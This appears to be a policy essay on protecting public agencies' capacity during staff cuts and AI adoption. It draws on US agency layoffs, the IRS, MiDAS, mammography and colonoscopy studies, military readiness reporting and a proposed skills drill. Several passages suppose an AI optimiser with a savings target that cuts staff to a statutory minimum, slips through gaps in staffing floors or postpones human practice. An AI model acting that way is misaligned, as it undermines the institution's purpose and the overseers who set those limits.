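On 14 March 2025 Trump signed an order covering seven smaller bodies, including the agency that runs the broadcaster Voice of America and the institute that supports museums and libraries. They were to eliminate everything that no statute required and reduce the rest to the "minimum presence and function required", according to the order's text as quoted by Lawfare.

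The order treated what each statute required as a minimum and told managers to cut down to it. Few statutes had been written to set such a minimum. Congress usually specifies what an agency must do, sometimes what it may do, and almost never how many people it needs. Miller's *Trump Gets Nod to Fire Most CFPB Workers as Court Lifts Hold* quotes one observer as saying that the law that created the consumer bureau is "silent as to how to carry that out".

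The law says the bureau "shall" respond to complaints, publish certain reports and have an ombudsman, but only that it "may" write rules, investigate companies and bring cases against them. If the legal minimum includes only what the bureau "shall" do, the bureau could meet it without ever taking a lender to court.

Suppose the invented food-safety inspectorate has 122 employees. Under its statute, it "shall" answer complaints, which takes 20 people, and "shall" publish a yearly report, which takes two. It "may" inspect premises, which is the job of the other 100. A manager told to keep only what the law requires could dismiss all 100 inspectors, or 82 percent of the staff, and claim to have complied. The inspectorate would still receive complaints about kitchens but would have no inspectors to visit them.

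Judges could avoid this result by reasoning that Congress would not have created an enforcement agency to enforce nothing. That is a sensible way to read a statute, but judges can't derive a number from it. In the Voice of America case, *Widakuswara v. Lake*, a district judge had a somewhat more specific standard to apply, because the law requires the broadcaster to be a "consistently reliable and authoritative source of news". In April 2025 he ordered the government to restore enough programming to meet that standard. The broadcaster had worked in 49 languages. Its managers later argued, in effect, that a handful would be enough, and a judge has no obvious way to calculate how many a reliable news service needs.

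According to Lawfare, the appeals court in the same litigation seemed to accept that judges could block layoffs where an agency would otherwise fail to perform its legal duties. This lets courts protect capacity, but they have to determine case by case how much an agency needs, using evidence that mostly comes from its own managers. In the consumer bureau's case, the judges attempted this for 17 days, and the parties settled before anyone could try again. After nearly two years of litigation, no court has issued a final ruling on how many people the bureau needs to perform its duties.

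The Supreme Court has made such rulings harder to obtain early. In May 2025 the district judge in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* stopped layoffs at about twenty agencies, ruling that they may not reorganise on a large scale "in blatant disregard of Congress's mandates". The Supreme Court suspended her order in July because it thought the president's general instruction to plan layoffs was probably lawful. It expressed no view on any agency's plan. Plaintiffs therefore have to challenge the plans one by one, and many of the staff may have gone by the time they see a plan.

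The foreign aid agency USAID is the clearest example of that delay. In early February 2025 the administration reportedly planned to keep about 290 of the agency's 10,000 employees. A judge temporarily stopped it from putting some of them on leave. By July the State Department had absorbed what remained of the agency. USAID's founding statute was still law, which would have satisfied a rule that protected only formal structure.

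### Inspectors general

In January 2025 Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs. He had the legal power to dismiss them, but he did not give Congress the 30 days' notice or the "substantive rationale" that the law required.

Eight of them sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the president had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them. Reinstatement would have achieved little, since the president could have sent Congress the required notice and dismissed them again a month later. A ban on dismissal without good cause would have protected them more than a notice requirement, but many lawyers think it would unconstitutionally limit the president's control over executive officials.

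Deputies took over most of the vacant posts, so the offices kept their investigators, their budgets and the right of access to records that Congress had strengthened in 2016. But a deputy who hopes for the permanent job, or who has just seen the boss dismissed, has a reason to avoid reports that would annoy the president. Although the dismissals removed only 17 people out of thousands, they might change what the rest choose to investigate. Nobody has shown that they did, because there is no record of investigations that were never opened.

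The offices also share a council that trains their staff and hosts many of their websites. From October 2025 the White House budget office withheld the council's funds, although Congress had provided for them. The council had to take its main public website offline, along with the reports and the forms people could use to report fraud. The budget office released part of the money the following month, after two senior Republican senators objected.

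A small sum was enough to do this because every office depended on the same service. The inspectorate's equivalent would be a laboratory shared with twenty other inspectorates. If the floors cover each inspectorate's budget but not the laboratory's, an optimiser can stop the testing at all of them with a single cut. Freeman and Jacobs expected action by Congress to be the most important remedy, and two of its members recovered part of the council's money within weeks. By contrast, the dismissed inspectors won their case but were not reinstated.

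### The case for letting an elected president shrink an agency

The administration defends the cuts partly by arguing that voters chose a president who had promised to cut the bureaucracy. Courthouse News reported that, more than a year after the election, Justice Department lawyer Eric McArthur told the full appeals court that the injunction still kept the bureau at about the size Joe Biden had left it. He argued that courts were blocking "lawful reforms for which the American people voted".

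The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's statute lets its director "fix the number of" its employees, so Congress gave the staffing decision to someone the president chooses. Congress also left the bureau mostly free to organise its internal affairs. A director who believes that 556 people can do the work may be right. Agencies do accumulate staff they no longer need, and a staff union is not a neutral judge of how many employees there should be.

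The Justice Department went further and claimed that courts have no authority over how the executive branch runs an agency, according to American Banker's *Appeals court agrees to rehear CFPB union's case*. The weaker claim that courts are poorly suited to supervising an agency is more persuasive, because judges know little about running a financial regulator, and an order that covers contracts, leases and software makes them responsible for decisions they can't assess well. The appeals court's conduct in April 2025 supports this, since the judges had the authority to check the bureau's assessments and chose not to.

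Freeman and Jacobs accept much of the democratic argument. A new president may appoint nearly 4,000 officials, pause unfinished regulations, change enforcement priorities and propose shrinking the civil service. They object only to preventing an agency from doing what Congress assigned to it. Members of Congress are elected too, so the bureau's statute reflects voters' choices as much as the president's programme does. In 2025 Congress nearly halved the bureau's funding cap but kept the bureau. Closing it through layoffs would have overridden both that decision and the original decision to create it.

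This reply is convincing against a plan to remove 90 percent of the staff while the duties stay the same, but much less decisive against the plan to keep 556 employees. There is a wide range between a bureau that obviously can't function and one that is merely smaller than its supporters would like. Within that range, reasonable people disagree about what the statute requires, and elected officials have a good claim to decide.

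Just Security reports that in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the removal of a federal trade commissioner, the conservative Justice Neil Gorsuch worried about how many ways presidents can increase their influence over agencies, including through exceptions to the laws that protect ordinary civil servants. The same concern about too much power in one office is the reason for wanting officials who can refuse orders.

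For a drafter, the most serious objection to capacity constraints is the democratic one, that any floor lets a government bind its successors. A government that expected to lose an election could double the number of inspectors from 100 to 200 in its last months. If the law set the floor at current staffing, the next government would have to keep all 200, whatever the voters had decided.

The objection depends on who can lift the constraint. If nobody could, voters would permanently lose control of the inspectorate's size. If the legislature can change the number by ordinary law, the floor binds only people and systems below the legislature, including an AI system that the government has told to save money. Nobody elected the AI system, so it has no democratic claim of its own to decide that 60 inspectors are enough. The minister who instructed it has such a claim, but can propose that number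 to the legislature and argue for it in public. At the consumer bureau, a floor of this kind would have allowed Congress's cut to the funding cap but stopped the layoff notices of April 2025.

It would also be slow, and a divided legislature might never agree to lower a number that everyone knew was too high. *Reorganizing the Administrative State* (2026) proposes a permanent statute that would give both the president and Congress a role in reorganising agencies, partly to give courts clearer guidance when they review the result. The procedure could set a deadline for Congress to vote on each plan, so that a president with a good case for a smaller inspectorate would get a decision. The inspectors would keep working until the vote.

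## Observed uses of AI in place of institutional staff

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, lost more than a quarter of its staff in 2025 and began using AI agents in three of its offices that year. It counts its returns, audits and phone calls, so outsiders can compare the work that machines kept going with the work that still needed people.

### How the tax agency lost its people

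The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) counted 31,273 departures from the IRS between January 2025 and January 2026 in its *Snapshot Report* (2026). After new hires, the net loss was 28 percent of the workforce. About a third of the revenue agents, who audit people and businesses, had left.

Almost nobody left the IRS through a completed layoff. More than 21,600 employees accepted offers to resign while staying on the payroll for some months. The IRS sent layoff notices to about 1,600 others but cancelled them all after court orders. It also sent dismissal notices to 7,315 employees on probation and later let them return, but by then 4,419 had resigned or taken an incentive to leave. As at the consumer bureau, a ban on dismissals would have prevented only a small part of the staff losses.

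To undo some of the damage, the agency then invited back 1,262 of the people who had accepted deferred resignation, and 422 returned. In February 2026 it also moved 1,173 employees from other units to the division that helps taxpayers, mostly to answer phones or manage those who did. More than half of them held grades that often include senior managers and technical specialists, and they kept their grades and pay. A quality term based on the number of senior specialists would still have included those who were answering phones.

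### AI agents in a shrinking agency

In November 2025 the IRS began introducing Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent program, in its legal office, its appeals office and the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which helps people who have problems with the agency. The agents summarise cases and search files. A Salesforce executive told Axios that the agents may not make final decisions or pay out money (*IRS deploys AI agents*, 2025). An official in the legal office said the staff cuts probably had causes other than AI. By that account, the IRS is mainly a case of hollowing-out, and AI was introduced afterwards to help with the remaining work.

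The IRS had been using other kinds of AI for years. *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 126 uses in June 2025, up from the 10 the IRS had reported in August 2022. In most of the uses aimed at fraud and unpaid tax, a model scores tax returns for risk and an official decides whether to investigate.

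The staff cuts also affected the people who built and supervised these systems. One technology team was supporting 11 AI projects in January 2025. By May it had lost half its staff and two support contracts, and it paused or suspended work on 10 of the projects. The group that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three quarters of its people, counting contractors. The office that buys technology lost over 40 percent of its staff in about a month, and about 80 percent of the AI projects depended to some degree on contracts.

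Officials told GAO that they might never use one model for selecting tax returns to audit, because too few auditors remained to audit the returns it selected. They also expected that, over time, fewer audits would leave less data for training new models or updating old ones when tax law changes, since the models learn from past audit results. Auditors and audit-selection AI are therefore complements, like the inspectors and lawyers in the hypothetical food-safety inspectorate.

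In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026), a law professor, sees more promise in the same combination of fewer experts and more AI. He notes that federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", while cutting expert staff. He argues that AI could let courts and Congress question an agency's technical reasoning directly, where they now mostly check that it followed procedure. Judges would defer to agencies that had properly audited their AI, so the plan depends on somebody doing the audits. At the IRS, voice bots and chatbots handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, up from 5 million a year earlier. Yet Glover (2026), in *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*, reported that in June 2026 the inspector general was still telling the agency to develop a way to measure the accuracy of its debt-collection chat applications.

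### Record receipts and fewer audits

The 2026 filing season went better than many people had feared. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) credits improved technology above all. (Its staff drafted parts of the report with AI and checked them.) The results were much worse where a taxpayer needed a person:

| Work | Who or what does most of it | Result |
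|---|---|---|
| Processing individual tax returns | Software | 138.6 million in the 2026 season, up 0.4% |
| Reminding people of unpaid tax or missing returns | Software, then staff | Collection revenue up 17% from 2023 to 2025 |
| Answering calls about unpaid balances | Staff | 31% of callers reached a person, after 45 minutes on average |
| Answering calls from people who must prove their identity to get a refund | Staff | 19% reached a person, after 20 minutes |
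| Auditing individuals | Staff | 30% fewer new audits in 2025 than in 2024 |

The staff cuts do not explain all the bad results. The IRS moved employees from some phone lines to letters and account problems, as the Taxpayer Advocate Service had recommended. Identity theft victims wait about 20 months for the agency to resolve their cases, but the wait was already about 19 months in 2023.

The link between staff and audits is clearer. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the IRS division that audits small businesses paused new audits from March to September 2025 because it did not know what resources it would have. Revenue from audits fell by 35 percent that year after rising by 41 percent the year before, which left it about 8 percent below its 2023 level (1.41 × 0.65 = 0.92).

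The number of IRS audit and collection staff followed a similar path, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. It rose from 20,098 in September 2023 to 27,217 a year later, then fell to 19,612 in September 2025 and 17,517 by January 2026. Temporary funding that ran out in December 2025 had paid for the increase, so some of these staff might have left anyway. A floor fixed at the 2023 level would have let the agency cut about 7,100 staff from the September 2024 peak without breaching it.

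Little of this was visible in the IRS's revenue. Taxpayers paid a record $5.3 trillion in 2025, and revenue from all enforcement fell by only 5 percent. Treasury officials say that enforcement revenue then rose by 12 percent in the first five months of the next fiscal year. But *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, a Reuters story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, reports that most enforcement revenue comes from unpaid balances and that audits often take years to produce any. Much of the revenue from audits the IRS did not open in 2025 would have arrived later, so headcount gave an earlier warning than revenue did.

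### A fraud detector in Michigan and a screening programme in Sweden

Michigan's unemployment agency gave software more authority than the IRS did. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a system that could decide on its own that someone had claimed benefits fraudulently. The agency also laid off roughly a third of its staff. The journalist Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that when the state reviewed 40,195 fraud findings the system had made alone, it found 85 percent of them wrong. Of another 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, 44 percent were wrong. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure what they contributed, but their involvement clearly did not make the findings reliable.

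One of the best-measured successes comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that procedure or to one in which AI first scored the images for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images, and two read the rest. The AI procedure reduced the number of readings by 44 percent and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the normal procedure. In a follow-up published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, the team counted cancers that appeared between screenings, a number that should rise if screening misses more cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Chance could explain the difference, but the result is good evidence that the AI procedure was no worse.

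Requiring people to do all the second readings would have left about 75 of those cancers undetected at screening, which is a serious harm to accept in order to preserve human reading. However, the Swedish radiologists trained when two people read every image, and a short trial cannot show how well later radiologists will read after years of seeing far fewer images.

### Do people who work with AI lose their skills?

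The study that made this worry prominent looked at colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths called adenomas that can become cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published it in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths, but still performed some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

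The most obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the highlights and searched less carefully without them, but two other figures make this less certain. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74 percent more than in the first, so the doctors may have been rushed. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, which is also below the original unaided rate. Lost skill would not explain that, but heavier workloads or healthier patients could.

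In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin avoided this problem by randomly choosing which half of 52 programmers got an AI assistant for tasks with an unfamiliar software library. In a quiz afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The assisted group was not significantly faster at the tasks. Those who asked the assistant to explain ideas did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code.

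The programmer study is stronger evidence about cause, but the programmers failed to learn something new in about an hour, while the doctors may have lost a skill built over thousands of examinations. An institution could suffer both losses, because it needs new staff to learn and experienced staff to stay in practice. Neither study followed people for years or tested whether they recovered after they stopped using AI.

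### A stock that use renews

Economists distinguish a flow, such as this year's inspections, from a stock, such as the skill that makes next year's possible. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems as a stock that people renew by diagnosing, testing and correcting things themselves. Let z be the stock, from 0 to 1, let s be the amount of this exploratory work that people still do, and let a be the intensity of AI use. In the simplest version,

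change in z = η s z² (1 − z) − ρ (1 − s) z.

The first term is renewal through use and the second is decay, with speeds set by η and ρ. The z² means that skill is easier to rebuild where much of it survives, because novices learn faster among experienced colleagues than alone. AI that supplies answers reduces exploratory work, and in Battu's illustration s = 0.85 − 0.6a, with η = 4 and ρ = 1.

For each moderate level of AI use, the equation then gives a high level at which the stock can settle and a lower threshold. Above the threshold the stock recovers to the high level, and below it the stock decays towards zero:

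| AI use (a) | Exploratory work (s) | Threshold | Level at which the stock settles if it starts above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | none | none: the stock always decays |

The break comes at a = 0.58. Suppose the food-safety inspectorate lets AI diagnose nearly everything for some years, and its stock falls to 0.2. If it then cuts AI use to 0.3, where the threshold is 0.14, it slowly recovers. If it cuts AI use only to 0.5, where the threshold is 0.29, it keeps losing capacity, although an inspectorate that had never gone beyond 0.5 would have stayed at 0.71. Once the stock is below 0.05, even giving up AI altogether does not bring it back. The inspectorate would have to hire experts or retrain its staff until the stock was above the threshold again.

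The IRS's attempt to rehire is consistent with the model, since two thirds of the people it invited back did not come. But they had left for reasons unrelated to AI, and the model is an illustration that Battu did not fit to data. The threshold comes from the assumption behind z². If skill is instead easiest to rebuild when little is left, recovery is smooth and lost capacity returns. With these numbers, an institution that gives up AI completely can also recover from almost any loss, so the danger is mainly in giving up AI only partly.

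The result also reverses if AI increases exploratory work, for example by offering several hypotheses for a person to test. The programmers who asked for explanations fit that part of the model. To test the threshold, Battu proposes bringing teams to the same level of AI use by different routes, then giving them an unfamiliar problem. If only current AI use matters, the teams should do equally well.

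Under the model, an institution might go too far in replacing staff with AI without anyone acting in bad faith, because whoever introduces the AI gets the savings now, while later managers and the public bear most of the loss of skill. A minister with four years in office therefore has a strong incentive to introduce it, as does an optimiser with a yearly savings target.

### Reviewers who catch mistakes and reviewers who don't

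Governments often respond to concerns about AI decisions by having a person approve each one. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this kind of review in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

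In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and a model shows them a risk score for each report. A technical fault made some of these scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) compared how staff responded to correct and incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the model's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

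One plausible reason is that these staff had evidence of their own, because they had heard the callers and could look up the family's records. The radiologists had only the image that the AI had supposedly read. If that explanation is right, a reviewer's access to information matters as much as the right to say no. For example, an inspector who sees only the AI's summary of a kitchen is unlikely to notice what it leaves out.

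People may also defer to any adviser, human or AI. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). Replacing the AI with a senior colleague would not necessarily make the reviewer more independent.

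Human review of an AI's work becomes harder to judge as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong in one file out of 20, an inspector who reads 500 files a year should reject about 25, and one who rejects none is not reading them. If it is wrong in one file out of 1,000, a careful inspector and a careless one will both usually finish the year without rejecting anything. The careful one also gets almost no practice at spotting mistakes.

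### Three outcomes and the rules that would catch them

Institutions that adopt AI can end up with more capacity, with fewer people doing the same work, or with the same people approving what the AI decides. Each calls for a different capacity constraint:

| Outcome | Closest observed case | Constraint that would catch it | How it could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds to the staff's work | AI that scores tax returns for auditors | None needed, unless people's share of important decisions falls; then a minimum share of those decisions | Sending the cases that matter to the AI's share |
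| AI replaces staff and results hold up | Second readings of mammograms | A staffing floor with a duty to fill vacancies, or a ban on transferring duties | Letting people leave first and bringing in AI later |
| Staff remain as approvers | Michigan's fraud findings with some human involvement | Guaranteed time, independent information and unaided practice | Counting a signature as a decision |

Hiring freezes leave a gap in New York's LOADinG Act, and events at the IRS show how that gap could arise in practice. People left the agency during a freeze, and some of their work stopped before any AI took it up. A duty to fill vacancies would close the gap, but it would also have blocked part of Sweden's gain. The duty therefore makes most sense for work in which the institution needs people for more than their output.

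Staff who only approve AI output are the hardest to protect against because, like experts ordered to stand down, they still count towards every staffing floor. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, argues that a finished document used to be evidence that somebody understood the matter, and that with AI it no longer is. Yao warns that an agency can send out correct decisions that none of its employees could explain or repair. The argument is conceptual and has no data behind it, but Yao deliberately assumes AI that carries out every task perfectly, so better models do not refute it.

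More capable AI tools weaken some of the evidence. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) argues that AI output first hides and then erodes an organisation's abilities. It relies partly on a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI, but the tools in that trial were far weaker than today's coding agents. Today's agents might also let a few people restart the projects that the IRS paused, although someone would still have to decide whether the finished systems were fit to use. Michigan's error rates come from a 2013 system and are weak evidence of how often a current model would wrongly accuse someone of fraud. The evidence on deference and lost practice is less affected, because it concerns how people behave when they have a good adviser.

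The most direct way to keep staff in practice is to have them decide some cases before they see the AI's answer. Suppose an inspectorate uses AI to choose which kitchens to inspect, and one in five of those inspections finds a serious violation, compared with one in ten when inspectors choose for themselves. If inspectors choose 1,000 of the 5,000 inspections each year, the inspectorate finds 100 fewer serious violations than if the AI chose them all. If the AI's rate improves to two in five, the difference grows to 300. As the AI gets better, keeping staff in practice therefore means missing more violations, and cost-cutters come under more pressure to drop the rule.

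## Readiness ratings and drills: testing capacity directly

Even if an inspectorate sets aside cases for its staff to practice on, someone has to test them to find out whether they could still do the work if its AI system failed. Armed forces are familiar with this problem, because a unit may go years without fighting while its government still needs to know whether it could fight.

### How the US Army grades a unit

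US Army units report their readiness every month. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2010), which has a newer edition from 2022, the commander grades four areas from 1 (best) to 4:

| Area | What the grade measures | What the grade leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Available soldiers as a share of those required, in total, by trained specialty and by senior rank | Turnover |
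| Equipment on hand | Equipment the unit has or could get within 72 hours, compared with what it should have | Whether the equipment works |
| Equipment condition | How much of the important equipment works | Equipment the unit lacks |
| Training | The share of its essential tasks that the unit performs to standard | How many more days of training it needs |

The unit's overall rating is the worst of its four grades. A unit that scores 1 for personnel, 2 for equipment on hand, 3 for equipment condition and 1 for training therefore rates a 3, meaning it can carry out many but not all parts of its mission. Averaging the grades would give 1.75 and hide the poor condition of its equipment. The Army's method suits complementary inputs. It would give the lowest rating to the hypothetical food-safety inspectorate that kept all 100 inspectors but lost nine tenths of its legal budget.

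Commanders may not alter the four grades, but they may change the overall rating if they think it describes the unit inaccurately. A battalion commander can change it by one level without approval, by two with a more senior officer's approval, and by three with approval from army headquarters. The training grade also depends on judgement, because commanders assess their own units' performance.

Separately, commanders state whether the unit can carry out each essential task. A "yes" should be based on observed performance where possible. A "qualified yes" means the commander expects the unit to succeed but nobody has seen it do so.

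CSBA, a defence think tank, objects that readiness measures are still almost entirely inputs. That is true of the first three grades. The training grade is closer to a test, but the person who assigns it has a stake in the result.

### What the auditors found

GAO's *Military Readiness* (2011), an audit for Congress, found that about 49 percent of Marine Corps readiness reports were late, though more than half of those were late by four days or fewer. One Army official had already briefed his commander by 14 December on the report for 15 January. The share of Army units rated 4 that still answered "yes" when asked whether they could do their job rose from 14 percent in January 2009 to 21.5 percent two years later. The rules allow a "yes" from these units if the commander explains it, but some commanders did not.

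The Army had also told units just back from deployment to report a special rating of 5, "not prepared", whatever their real condition, so that headquarters could see which units were recovering. The rating therefore no longer measured those units' readiness, even though nobody was lying. The Defense Department rejected the auditors' recommendations, partly because it thought other data supplied the missing information.

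GAO mainly checked the reports against the Army's and Marines' own rules. It did not send units into the field to see whether those rated 1 outperformed those rated 3, so its findings are more about whether the reports followed the rules than whether the ratings were accurate.

The official system also generally leaves out the administrative units that recruit, train and supply fighting units, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Military Readiness*. A food-safety inspectorate has more in common with these administrative units than with a tank battalion. In 2025 the Pentagon cut about 78,000 civilian posts, roughly a tenth of the total, without evaluating the effect on readiness (Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*).

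### Training that took place only on paper

Wong and Gerras (2015), in *Lying to Ourselves*, asked why officers send in reports they know to be false. Both were retired officers teaching at the US Army War College, and they held discussions with scores of serving officers. Most began by denying that they had ever filed a false report. After about 20 minutes, examples began to emerge:

- A nine-man squad had to complete an online course, so its cleverest member took it nine times and collected nine certificates.
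- A unit recorded its quarterly training on preventing sexual assault as done after telling its platoons over the radio, "Don't touch girls."
- For months a captain reported 90 percent of his vehicles as ready, knowing that they would all break down if anyone moved them.

Wong and Gerras put most of the blame on the number of requirements. A 2002 study found that company commanders had to provide 297 days of training a year, when only 256 days were available. Admitting that a unit had skipped something was seldom acceptable. Commanders therefore chose which tasks to do properly and which only to report, and after enough false signatures they stopped thinking of it as lying.

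The officers were not a random sample, so the study cannot show how often this happens. But Pentagon staff who received the reports also said they did not believe them, and had little reason to make that up. Military records still contain bad news, though. *No Army ground vehicles met service's readiness standard in FY-24, GAO finds* (Minadeo and Wilson, 2025) describes an audit in which every type of Army ground vehicle fell short of the Army's own target.

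The finding is a problem for plans to protect an inspectorate by setting a long list of floors, quality terms and duties. If its managers cannot meet all of them at once, some compliance reports will be false, even if no optimiser is trying to game the rules. Wong and Gerras recommend fewer requirements, and leaders who will accept an honest report of 85 percent compliance.

### What airline pilots forget

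Airlines can test pilots more directly by putting them in a simulator and switching off the automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, did this with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots. The researchers chose an airport that most of the pilots had never flown to and told the copilot to carry out orders but offer no advice.

The 16 pilots could still steer by hand and read their instruments reasonably well, although only two ever practised with all the aids off. They did much worse without the flight computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and works out what comes next. Seven misjudged the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

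The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and introduced faults in the instruments. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but fewer worked out what. When one altimeter failed, the five pilots who did not compare it with the others all strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 of the 16 let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off.

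The study did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so it cannot show how much skill each had lost. But all of them reported thorough early training in navigating without the computer, and none had practised it since. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, which suggests that skill depends partly on whether people follow what the automation is doing.

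Inspectors mostly do the kind of thinking that the pilots found hard, such as noticing that a temperature log cannot be right and deciding what to check next, so testing whether they can still take a swab would reveal little.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, had already issued an alert about manual flying in 2013, which it updated in 2017, according to Informa Markets' *The Crosscheck*. Current rules require airlines to train pilots in certain manoeuvres by hand, including flying without reliable airspeed readings. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which the FAA lists as active, adds advice that airlines may follow or replace with an equivalent.

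Under that advice, airlines should not set a floor for hand-flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. They should encourage pilots to fly by hand and let the captain decide when it is safe. This works if captains want to stay in practice, but an optimiser told to save money could find a reason every day to postpone it.

The FAA also cautions that pilots know many of the required exercises so well that good performance may not reflect their underlying skill. In the simulator study, pilots who had practised instrument faults in their regular training handled them no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures. A useful drill therefore has to include something that participants do not expect.

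### A yearly drill for the inspectorate

The inspectorate could run a drill as follows, with an outside body, such as the national audit office, as the examiner:

1. On a date it has kept secret, the examiner draws 40 of the 100 inspectors from the payroll and 200 premises from the register of food businesses, and assigns each inspector five premises at random.
2. Those inspectors lose all access to AI for the five cases. The other 60 carry on as usual.
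3. Each inspector ranks the five premises by risk from the original records, then inspects them all and decides which violations should go to court.
4. The examiner's own experts inspect the same premises at the same time, without seeing the inspectors' results.

At 30 hours each, the 200 cases take 6,000 hours, or 4 percent of the inspectors' working year. Most of that time is still useful because the cases are real inspections. The examiner needs the equivalent of four full-time experts and must immediately report any danger the inspectors miss.

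The pass marks below are illustrative, and a real inspectorate would need a few trial drills to set them.

| What the examiner scores | Pass mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An average of 36 hours a case or less | People will be somewhat slower without AI |
| Violations found | At least 80 percent of the serious violations that the experts found | Even good inspectors miss some |
| False accusations | No more than 5 percent of clean premises | Otherwise inspectors could pass by accusing everyone |
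| Choice of target | At least 40 percent of violations in the premises that inspectors ranked first | Guessing would give about 20 percent |

Luck affects the result. Suppose the experts find 20 serious violations, and the inspectors must find 16 of them to pass. Inspectors who each have a 90 percent chance of catching a violation would fail about 4 percent of the time, and inspectors with a 60 percent chance would pass about 5 percent of the time. But inspectors whose chance had slipped to 75 percent would still pass about 41 percent of the time. Because a single drill detects a collapse much better than a gradual decline, the examiner should also combine results from several years.

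The drill cannot replace a staffing floor because it measures the inspectors' skill, not their number. With 20 excellent inspectors instead of 100, the inspectorate could meet every pass mark, since the examiner would test all 20, but it could complete only about 830 inspections a year at 36 hours each.

Failing a drill has to have automatic consequences, because publishing a bad result may change nothing. In March 2026 GAO told the Senate that US military readiness had declined over two decades and that more than 150 of its nearly 200 recommendations still needed action (*Military Readiness*, 2026). If the inspectorate failed, it could not cut staff or move more work to AI until it passed. Every inspector would handle one case in five without AI and be trained in whatever had gone wrong, and the examiner would repeat the drill after six months. After a second failure, people would again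 choose which cases go to court instead of AI, and the inspectorate would have to hire experienced inspectors from elsewhere, since practice alone may not rebuild skill that has mostly been lost.

A failed drill must never justify replacing the inspectors. If it did, an optimiser could save their salaries by leaving them untrained and letting them fail. Individual inspectors also shouldn't lose promotions over poor scores, because that would recreate the pressure that led Army officers to sign for training that never happened.

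### How to cheat in the drill

If managers learn the date of a test in advance, they can spend the previous month coaching everyone and then return to normal. The examiner should choose the date at random, announce it that morning, and keep the content secret until then too. Wong and Gerras report that nearly half the nuclear missile launch officers at one US Air Force base took part in or knew about cheating on an exam about their launch systems.

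An inspectorate could game a drill with a show team, a few experts whom managers keep in training for it, much like the soldier who took the course nine times. Choosing participants at random from the payroll largely prevents this. Suppose 20 inspectors catch 90 percent of violations and the other 80 catch 50 percent. A random group would on average catch 58 percent, or about 12 violations out of 20, and would probably fail. Managers might respond by sending weak inspectors on leave, so the examiner should later test anyone who was absent without a good reason, using new cases.

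It is harder to keep the inspectorate from choosing easy cases. If it supplies the list of premises, it can leave out the meat plants, so the examiner needs a register that someone else maintains and should reserve a fixed share of the sample for difficult premises. Sending inspectors to unfamiliar districts, as Casner and colleagues sent pilots to an unfamiliar airport, prevents them from relying on last year's answers. But it also prevents them from using local knowledge, which is part of their skill, so perhaps half of each inspector's cases should come from their own district.

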